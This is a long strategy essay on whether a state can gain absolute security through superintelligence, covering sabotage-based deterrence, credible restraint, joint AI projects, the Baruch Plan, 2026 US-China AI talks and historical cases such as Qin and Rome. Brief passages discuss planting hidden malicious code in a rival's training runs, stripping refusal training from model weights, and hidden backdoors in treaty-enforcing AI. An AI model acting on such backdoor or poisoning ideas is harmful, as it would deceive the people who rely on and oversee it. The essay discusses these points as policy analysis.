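Hendrycks and Khoja think great powers can already do this. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A leader could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its AI research.

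A leading state whose training runs keep failing because of sabotage has not gained absolute security, but unlike a state at war, it may be no less safe than when it started. Sabotage would therefore make the pursuit self-defeating only if it escalated or provoked a lasting rivalry.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives rough odds for a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the rival. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks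 and colleagues predict.

Delaney's figures are one analyst's guesses. They include a step in which the United States backs down, but the self-defeat claim does not need that step, because a war would also defeat the pursuit. Without that step, the figures give a 42% chance that rivals would interrupt an American bid for superintelligence. A government would have reason to take that chance seriously, but could not count on rivals to interrupt.

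### What rivals could observe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* examines the conditions such a regime has to meet. Rivals must be able to see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development is harder to see than a missile launch because it has no equivalent single moment. The leader can add computing power a little at a time without ever giving its rivals an obvious reason to act. It may also hide data centres or spread the work over many sites. Even if the work is in the open, outsiders may misjudge what a system can do. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about the balance of power, noting that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

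Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals act when a state hands AI research over to a huge fleet of AI systems that design their successors without human help. They think this red line need not be exact. For example, the United States has never said precisely how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

That answer is reasonable for deterrence, but it leaves a timing problem. Since AI already does much of the coding, researchers will probably cross the line between AI-assisted and autonomous research gradually. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the process could then finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years.

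Poor visibility could also cause a war by mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, object that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race itself and say their proposals, including agreed ladders of escalation, would reduce the danger. Even if they are right, the leader in the race would still be at risk, because a rival might attack a project nowhere near a decisive advantage.

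### Whether a strike would work

The methods a rival is most likely to use are also the ones least likely to stop a determined leader. Delaney ranks the options from least to most severe: cyberattacks, covert sabotage such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

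Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the middle of this range is available. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the leader could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or protect the sites. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, asks what a few months of delay would achieve even if the sabotage succeeded.

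A six-month halt would wipe out a six-month lead if the rival kept working, however large an advantage in capability that lead had brought. It would matter little to a leader several years ahead. Continuing to work would also be risky for the rival. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

There may be subtler methods. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or simply claim that it had. American commanders might then be afraid to rely on their own systems, and a state that does not trust its AI cannot easily use it to disarm a nuclear power. This would cost little and would not require destroying any buildings, though it might fail if the leading state found a good way to check its models.

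Rehman and colleagues raise a different objection, that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. If it gives up its AI programme to avoid sabotage, it has lost the programme anyway, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state toward less alarming methods and make it spend money on defences. The objection is a good one against MAIM as a way of keeping the peace, but it is a weaker defence of pursuing absolute security, because a leader that ignores the threat can still lose its data centres.

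The leader could prepare by spreading out and protecting its AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants the United States to do so, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Neither proposal is a plan for winning the race, but the same defences would serve a state that did want to win, and a rival would have trouble telling the difference, which recreates the security dilemma. Good defences may persuade the rival that a strike is pointless, or they may remove its milder options and leave it to choose between submission and something much more violent.

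### Whether leaders would believe the threat in time

In the worked example, *r* is the rival's estimate of the chance, so a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will wait even if the danger is real.

In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash apply the factors that make preventive war more or less likely to AGI, and rate such an attack as unlikely. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. He sees this as awkward for government advisers, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them readier to attack, while keeping quiet means hoping that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

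The belief seems weak at present. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He agrees, because he thinks superintelligence will probably come in small steps, at different times in different fields, and no single moment will allow one state to impose its will. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Governments also treat training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, and would have to change their minds about both.

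Mowshowitz doubts that rival states would act in time. He notes that states have rarely launched strikes to stop a rival's weapons programme, even when it would have made strategic sense. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is much harder to define than a bomb, which gives a nervous government more excuses to do nothing.

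The leader will also be deterred only if it believes the rival's threat, and it may think the rival is bluffing. Under the first Trump administration, American policy was that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney think China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American officials could reason that it would and, if they were wrong, find out only when China attacked.

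Uncertainty could make conflict more or less likely. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract republished under a Spanish title, leaders who cannot tell how large or how close the danger is may feel more pressure to act, or they may refuse to take great risks over something so unclear.

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is compatible with *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Katzke and Futerman describe what well-informed governments would do if superintelligence were about to give one of them a decisive advantage. Few governments now seem to believe that such an advantage is close, and in the worked example a rival that puts *r* below 11% has no reason to fight. That belief could spread quickly, however, if AI produced a dramatic military advance.

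Whether a rival believes the threat early enough to respond depends on how fast AI improves. Delaney notes that if progress is too sudden, China may not notice until it is too late, and if progress is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks progress over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. The leader is therefore most likely to escape interference if AI improves very rapidly and unexpectedly, which would also leave it the least time for safety.

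## The view that complete security is possible only if it is shared

Some writers think a state can have complete security only if the order that removes every threat to it also protects the states that would otherwise have lost, and only if it cannot withdraw that protection later. Any other route, they argue, gives its rivals a motive to attack before it succeeds. Under such an order, Kissinger's maxim would fail. Rivals would have no reason to interfere, so the leading state would not need to succeed before they could sabotage it.

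The leader might keep its advantage but bind itself not to use it for conquest. Or several states might put the decisive technology under common control, so that none of them held the advantage alone. Either way, the weaker states need a guarantee they can rely on.

### How a leader might bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They do not assume that such an advantage is possible, but fear of one might still lead a rival to start a preventive war, which would hurt the United States even if it won. They therefore present restraint as being in the United States' own interest. They point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best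 chance of winning a nuclear war.

Rivals have little reason to believe a promise that costs nothing to make. A state can make its promise more believable by attaching a cost to it, and Patell and Guest borrow a classification of such costs from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Whether payment depends on its conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
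| Sunk | Now | No | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment | Later, often year after year | No | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets deposited with a third party |

Sunk costs do not help here, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader would lose 1 in a preventive war, and dominating the world would be worth 5 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one. The rival cannot tell which kind it faces, and it will attack unless the leader gives up 0.5 in some gesture of goodwill. A restrained leader would make the gesture, because losing 0.5 is better than losing 1. An aggressive leader would make it even more readily, because it would still gain 4.5. The gesture would deter an aggressive leader only if it meant giving up more than 6, and a restrained leader would rather fight than give up that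 much. So the rival learns nothing from the gesture. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the leader bears them whether or not it goes on to dominate.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make the leader worse off if it breaks its word. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 5 to remove even an aggressive leader's incentive to dominate.

A state that breaks a promise usually damages its reputation, though in this case the damage may matter little. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments normally punish a state in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might not care. Its government might still rather lead an admired country than rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest do not think that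 would be enough to hold it to its promise. They find reducible costs more promising because these depend less on anyone's opinion.

### Why a total advantage weakens promises

All of these methods face two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that has gained enormous power. If the American economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 10% of today's annual output would be worth only 1% of the new output.

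The other difficulty, the *type shift problem*, is that a government's intentions can change. Elections and appointments bring in new officials, and current ones may change their minds. No official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive strategic advantage would give, so a rival might expect even a well-meaning government to become more aggressive as it neared dominance.

Patell and Guest express this as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that a leader that now means well will have turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. Let *V* be the rival's loss if the leader tramples it, and *c* its loss from a preventive war. Waiting costs the rival *pV* on average, so it holds back only if

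*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, the rival will hold back only if it puts *p* at 10% or less. If the rival could instead stop the leader through sabotage, with consequences for itself only a hundredth as bad as being trampled, it would hold back only if it put *p* at 1% or less. A promise of restraint is therefore more likely to prevent a war than a cyberattack.

This condition assumes that the rival is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think real governments would doubt whether it was possible, whether the United States was on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. Adding these doubts to their condition makes it easier to meet. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the United States will get one. The rival then sees a 25% chance of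 facing an American advantage. If being trampled is still ten times as bad as war, the rival will now hold back as long as it thinks the chance of the United States using its advantage to trample it is below 40%. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs reassurance only until then.

But this kind of help depends on the doubt, which a dramatic advance in AI could remove. Promises that had been good enough would then become inadequate just when the rival had most reason to act. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who believed both that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample them.

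For the near future, they suggest combining several weak measures. The United States could keep talking to its rivals and appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they intend their AI systems to behave. Congress could also take more control over decisions to use force, but would need to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-driven first strike might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to expect such weapons.

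### Giving up the means of attack

A *foreclosure guarantee* would make it impossible for the leader to dominate anyone, even if it later wanted to. For example, the leader could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so even for their own government.

Patell and Guest think this would be very hard. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse harmful requests, and dangerous abilities may appear on their own as systems become generally more capable. Rivals would have to verify that every AI system they knew about was harmless and that the leader had no hidden ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusal training, so the leader would also have to show that it had not altered a system after inspection. Even a harmless system might contribute to ordinary research that someone later used to build a weapon.

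An AI system might also help to design a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider systems that refuse to build any successor without the same guarantee. But developers who could not remove such a guarantee might also be unable to correct a dangerous mistake, and the same method could fix a malicious principle in place as firmly as a good one.

Three more speculative ideas would constrain the leader from outside or through the design of its weapons:

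- **Escrow.** The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States could try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler put forward in the 1980s. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction or build unrestricted replacements. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, because the owner might fake an attack in order to unlock them. A weapon that disables itself on entering a rival's territory is simpler, since it needs only to know where it is.
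- **Automatic degradation.** A detected first strike would trigger damage to the leader's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 worked somewhat like this, since UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A rival, however, might fake the evidence of a first strike.

Escrow and automatic degradation are designed to leave the leading state open to harm, so a state that adopted them would give up absolute security for a lower risk of preventive war. Active shields come closer to giving everyone absolute security. They resemble the passive protection that Jervis described, which makes one state safer without endangering another. But a state with both a perfect shield and ordinary weapons could attack without fear of retaliation, so shields would protect everyone only if they made up most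 of the owner's arsenal or if its rivals had them too.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. They offer these ideas for a situation in which preventive war looks much more likely than it does now.

### Putting the advantage under common control

States could try to prevent any one of them from becoming the leader, instead of trusting one leader to restrain itself. The more ambitious proposals differ in what the states would share.

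States could use a treaty to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that would protect them all. Before giving up its own defences, a state would need to verify that the others had kept no secret weapons or AI projects, because any state that hid some could break the treaty during the handover. Afterwards, the authority could turn on its members if the checks on its power failed.

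A jointly run AI project is a smaller step. Katzke and Futerman mention several such proposals, including the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

The members would have to verify that nobody was running a rival project. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into a country's economy. They say verification has worked in the past under these conditions. But Patell and Guest argue that if dangerous abilities can emerge as a by-product of general progress, a company building a better commercial system may be doing much the same work as a weapons project. Inspectors might do better to look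 for very large concentrations of chips, although hiding or scattering them would make this harder too.

Members could also defect from inside the project. The country that hosted the data centres could seize them. Any member could copy the weights or learn the methods, then leave as a more capable rival than it was when it joined.

AI might also make agreements between states easier to enforce. Rendall and colleagues note that it could help monitor arms control treaties, and cite Bostrom, MacAskill and Moorhouse, among others, for the idea of AI-backed commitments. For example, states might give AI systems built to uphold a treaty the power to enforce it. This would address the type shift problem directly, because such a system would not face elections and, if its builders succeeded, its goals would not change.

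However, each state would have to verify the system's goals and how it would behave once it had power and nobody could correct it. The builders might leave themselves a hidden way to take control, or one government might keep a second system that obeyed only that government. The treaty system might also misinterpret its task. Joint construction would let each side inspect the other's work, but inspection would help little if one side could hide flaws better than the other could find them.

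Another proposal is to make conquest less appealing. Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, for the possibility that AI could largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. If everyone expected to become vastly richer, each state would have more to lose by fighting.

In a simple model, the more wealth is about to grow, the more likely a state must be to win before it prefers fighting to sharing. Assume that every doubling of a state's wealth is worth the same to it, and that two equal states can either split future growth evenly or fight for all of it, with the loser keeping what it has now. If total wealth is about to double, sharing gives each state one doubling, while the winner of a fight would end up with three times its present wealth, or about 1.6 doublings. A state would then prefer fighting only if its chance of winning were above about 63%. If wealth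 is about to grow a hundredfold, sharing is worth about 6.6 doublings and winning about 7.6, so its chance of winning would have to be above about 87%.

Abundance therefore makes a risky war much less attractive, but it does not restrain a state that is certain to win. It also does little to reassure a state that arms out of fear, since a rich country can still be conquered. Payments are easy to verify as they arrive, but a promise of future payments brings back the commitment problem, because the richest state could stop paying.

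Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that companies should make such promises early. A company could agree to share any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars with all of humanity. It would lose little by agreeing now because it would probably never earn that much. But a company or state that did would have much more to gain by breaking the promise, as the power shift problem implies.

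### The Baruch Plan

The United States has proposed international control of a decisive technology before, in 1946, when it alone had nuclear weapons. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted the original plan. The committee doubted that inspectors could detect every violation if countries kept their own nuclear industries, because the same materials could fuel reactors or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mines. Any mine or enrichment plant outside the authority would then be evidence of a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a state that seized those on its own territory would not gain an overwhelming lead.

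The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It offered other countries the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

The order of the plan's steps favoured the United States. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, and the members would put controls and punishments into effect. The United States would only then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full technical knowledge.

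Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs, and those that had any would destroy them within three months. Arrangements for enforcement would follow, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse the American plan. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own nuclear programme while the United States still had its bombs. American allies would probably have held a majority in the authority, which would have controlled an industry important to the Soviet economy. Without the veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked punishments it considered unfair. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused any plan that stopped him from getting one. Historians still disagree about whether he would have, and about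 how much the American government wanted an agreement.

At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme tried to solve two problems that a joint AI project would also face: how to recognise forbidden work and how to stop a host country from seizing the facilities. But neither government would accept the risk it faced during the transition. The American sequence left the Soviet Union exposed until the United States kept its promise to give up its bombs, while the Soviet sequence required the United States to give them up before it could be sure that nobody else was building one. Smaller steps taken by both sides together might reduce this risk. They would be harder to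 arrange for AI, because a country can destroy a bomb in front of witnesses but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

### Where diplomacy stands

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI risks, but so far they have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would need. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes the White House as calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government as calling them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments later set the next exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

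The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Shared testing methods could later help governments verify each other's claims, and an incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage, but neither would prevent a state from seeking or using a decisive advantage.

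Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides followed the rule perfectly, a human leader could still order an AI-enabled first strike. In Patell and Guest's terms the understanding is close to cheap talk, though they think continued diplomacy can change each side's view of the other and prepare the way for costlier commitments.

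*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and notes that Trump has two years left in office. The type shift problem concerns what happens when they are no longer in charge.

Other American actions may have made restraint harder to believe. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence at the summit and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi had said in July that no single country should develop AI as a "solo performance",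 though a government that is behind has an obvious interest in saying so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the speed of development and for governments to cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match it. Evaluators would give Beijing limited reassurance if they saw only American companies and China had not helped choose them. But they could develop the methods that any agreement between the two governments would need, and slower progress would give both sides more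 time to negotiate one.

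## Did earlier quests for absolute security fail because rivals were evenly matched?

If earlier quests for absolute security failed because rivals were evenly matched, a state whose rivals were much weaker should have been able to remove the threats it faced and stay safe. Four well-known lopsided cases can test this: the first Chinese empire, Rome after it destroyed Carthage, the United States while it alone had nuclear weapons, and the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed.

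Two failures among near-equals fit the parity explanation well. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe by 1810 but never defeated Britain, which used its wealth to tempt his allies away. He relied on those allies for half of the 600,000 troops he sent into Russia in 1812, and after that campaign failed, Prussia and Austria joined the coalition that beat him. Germany's naval building before 1914 helped push Britain to settle its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, and Germany then had to fight all three, joined in 1917 by the United States. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. But the list includes only rivals strong enough to threaten the leader, so it cannot show how leaders fare without such a rival.

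### How Qin beat rivals of its own size

Rough equality does not always stop one state from conquering the rest. In ancient China, independent states competed much as European states did later, and for more than three centuries no state that sought supremacy kept it. Then Qin, once one of the weaker great powers, defeated all the others and founded an empire in 221 BC. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) explains why the others did not stop it.

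From 356 BC Qin's rulers reorganised the state for war. They introduced universal conscription, replaced nobles with officials whose authority reached individual households, gave land to registered males and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. Other states had introduced most of these measures first, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin began 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it began 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

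Other states responded to these wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to halt its rise. The other states were strong enough to stop Qin for much of this period, but they often fought one another instead, as they did in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin was also not the obvious danger at first, since its rival Qi was stronger until about 288 BC. Qin turned the others against Qi, which an alliance crushed in 284 BC. By the time Qin was clearly the main threat, most of the remaining states were too weak to recover.

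Qin's rulers also used fraud and bribery. In 312 BC they promised the state of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Chu broke the alliance and received only six *li*. In 247 BC an alliance commanded by a general from the state of Wei defeated Qin's army. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin's armies also killed large numbers of defeated soldiers so that the losing states could not rebuild. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it.

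Parity gave Qin's rivals the means to resist, but in more than a century they mostly failed to act together. This is a reason to doubt that rivals would reliably sabotage a leading AI project before it succeeded. However, Qin rose slowly and by familiar methods, so for decades it did not look especially dangerous. A government that announces a race to superintelligence is behaving more like revolutionary France, which Hui contrasts with Qin because its innovations made it an unmistakable threat to everyone.

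### Balancing in eight international systems

If Qin were a rare exception, we could learn little from it about what usually happens when one state pulls ahead. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues checked whether states outside modern Europe normally combine to stop a would-be dominant power in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). Specialists wrote case studies of eight settings, most of them ancient, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Hui wrote the one on China.

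*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), a book from the same project, counts an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. Joining the strongest state against a local enemy does not count. The book tests outcome and process separately, because threatened states might have tried to balance and still lost. The outcome test is whether power stayed divided among two or more major states. The process test is whether threatened states formed alliances, built up their own strength and copied the leader's methods.

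In case after case, a single state came to dominate. Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that the evidence did not fit any theory in which international systems tend toward balance. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar conclusion in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary of his argument on the blog Duck of Minerva, he allowed that a weaker version of the theory might survive, in which states respond to one another's power but their responses are not predicted to produce a balance.

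Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might fail to combine against a dominant power. An alliance benefits every threatened state, so each would like to leave the effort to the others. Governments are often unsure which neighbour is the real danger. Reforms that would strengthen a state hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them. Empires also grow when their rulers find better ways to govern distant territory, which suggests that administration limited many of them more than other states' resistance did.

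These findings weaken the claim that the pursuit of dominance is bound to provoke effective resistance. They do not show that dominance is safe, because the study examined whether one state came out on top, not how secure it was afterward. The cases are also a poor guide to how often states achieve dominance, since there are only eight, some overlap in time and place, and they were deliberately drawn from outside modern Europe, where balances of power have been most durable. None of the states had nuclear weapons, which can make even a badly outnumbered state dangerous to attack.

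### Qin and Rome after victory

Qin had no rival of comparable strength after 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed in 206 BC. The First Emperor wanted to rule everything, not only the lands he had conquered, and he sent armies and labourers to several frontiers at once. His subjects also bore heavy taxes, military service and forced labour. Hui writes that obedience could mean starvation or death, so people had little left to lose by rebelling. When the emperor died, revolts spread across the empire and the dynasty fell.

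No foreign power caused the Qin dynasty's collapse. It fell partly because the emperor kept expanding after he had removed every major rival, which resembles the "permanent revolution" that Kissinger expected of powers that rest on force. But the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using Qin's administrative system and ruled for most of the next four centuries, which suggests that having no equals is not enough to bring a government down quickly.

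After defeating Carthage, its main rival, in 201 BC, Rome took away all but ten of the city's warships, imposed fifty years of payments and forbade it to wage war without Roman permission. Carthage was no longer a serious military threat, but some Romans still feared it. The senator Cato the Elder famously insisted that it must be destroyed, while Scipio Nasica is said to have argued for sparing it because Romans needed an enemy to keep them disciplined. Rome attacked in 149 BC, destroyed the city in 146 and enslaved the survivors. Rome already had what Wolfers calls objective security against Carthage, and it went to war to gain subjective security, or freedom from fear.

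Within thirteen years, a slave revolt had broken out in Sicily, and senators and their followers had killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus. In 91 BC Rome's Italian allies, who supplied about half of its soldiers, rebelled because Rome had refused them citizenship. Rome granted it to most of them to end the war. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched his army on the capital. Civil wars recurred until 30 BC, when the future emperor Augustus had sole control and the Republic existed only in name.

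The historian Sallust, writing in the last years of the Republic, thought fear of an enemy had kept Romans united, and that greed and ambition took over once Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Carthage had been nearly harmless for half a century by then. Modern historians also point to unequal landholding and to soldiers who relied on their generals for rewards. Rome's conquests contributed to both, but they had begun long before Carthage fell.

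The Roman state survived in the west until AD 476, more than six centuries after Carthage fell. Invading peoples from the north destroyed large Roman armies in 105 BC, and the Parthian Empire defeated another in 53 BC, but neither conquered Rome. Rome is therefore the best historical evidence that a state can gain lasting safety from conquest by removing its rivals. However, many of the people who ran the Republic died in the civil wars, and the rest lost control of the government.

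Some of Rome's later troubles came from having a frontier. Kaufman and colleagues note that Rome still faced peoples outside its control, from the tribes of Scotland to the Parthians, and that an expanding empire can draw new opponents into the system. A state that dominated the whole world with AI would have no frontier, but it would still have generals, allies and subjects, and Rome's own did more damage to the Republic than foreigners did.

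### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, but for much of that time it had very few. According to declassified government figures, its year-end stockpile was 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1948 the country had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble each bomb.

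In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They found that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. So the atomic monopoly meant the United States could do enormous damage to the Soviet Union but could not be sure of defeating it.

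Some people wanted the United States to exploit its atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged that the Soviet Union be told to withdraw from Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities destroyed.

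They were recommending that the stronger side wage preventive war or threaten it. A state that expects its rivals to catch up has a motive to attack, because its advantage is most useful before they do. Anyone who gained a short AI lead would likewise have to choose between using it and letting it lapse.

The United States let its nuclear advantage lapse. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor, and did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Military weakness must also have mattered, since the armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Truman administration proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan, and in September 1950 Truman publicly called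 preventive war a weapon of dictators.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended sooner than officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month, a close copy of an American design that spies including the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. Within about a decade, Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities, and the United States was more exposed to sudden destruction than it had ever been.

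That sequence looks self-defeating, especially as Stalin sped up his programme after Hiroshima. But Soviet scientists had begun work during the war, and their government might well have built the bomb even if the United States had been less threatening. The monopoly only partly tests the parity explanation, because the two sides were far apart in nuclear weapons but much closer in their ability to win a war in Europe. It does show that a lead in the most powerful weapon of the day is not the same as a decisive strategic advantage, and that leaders can badly overestimate how long they will keep that lead.

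### A superpower without a peer

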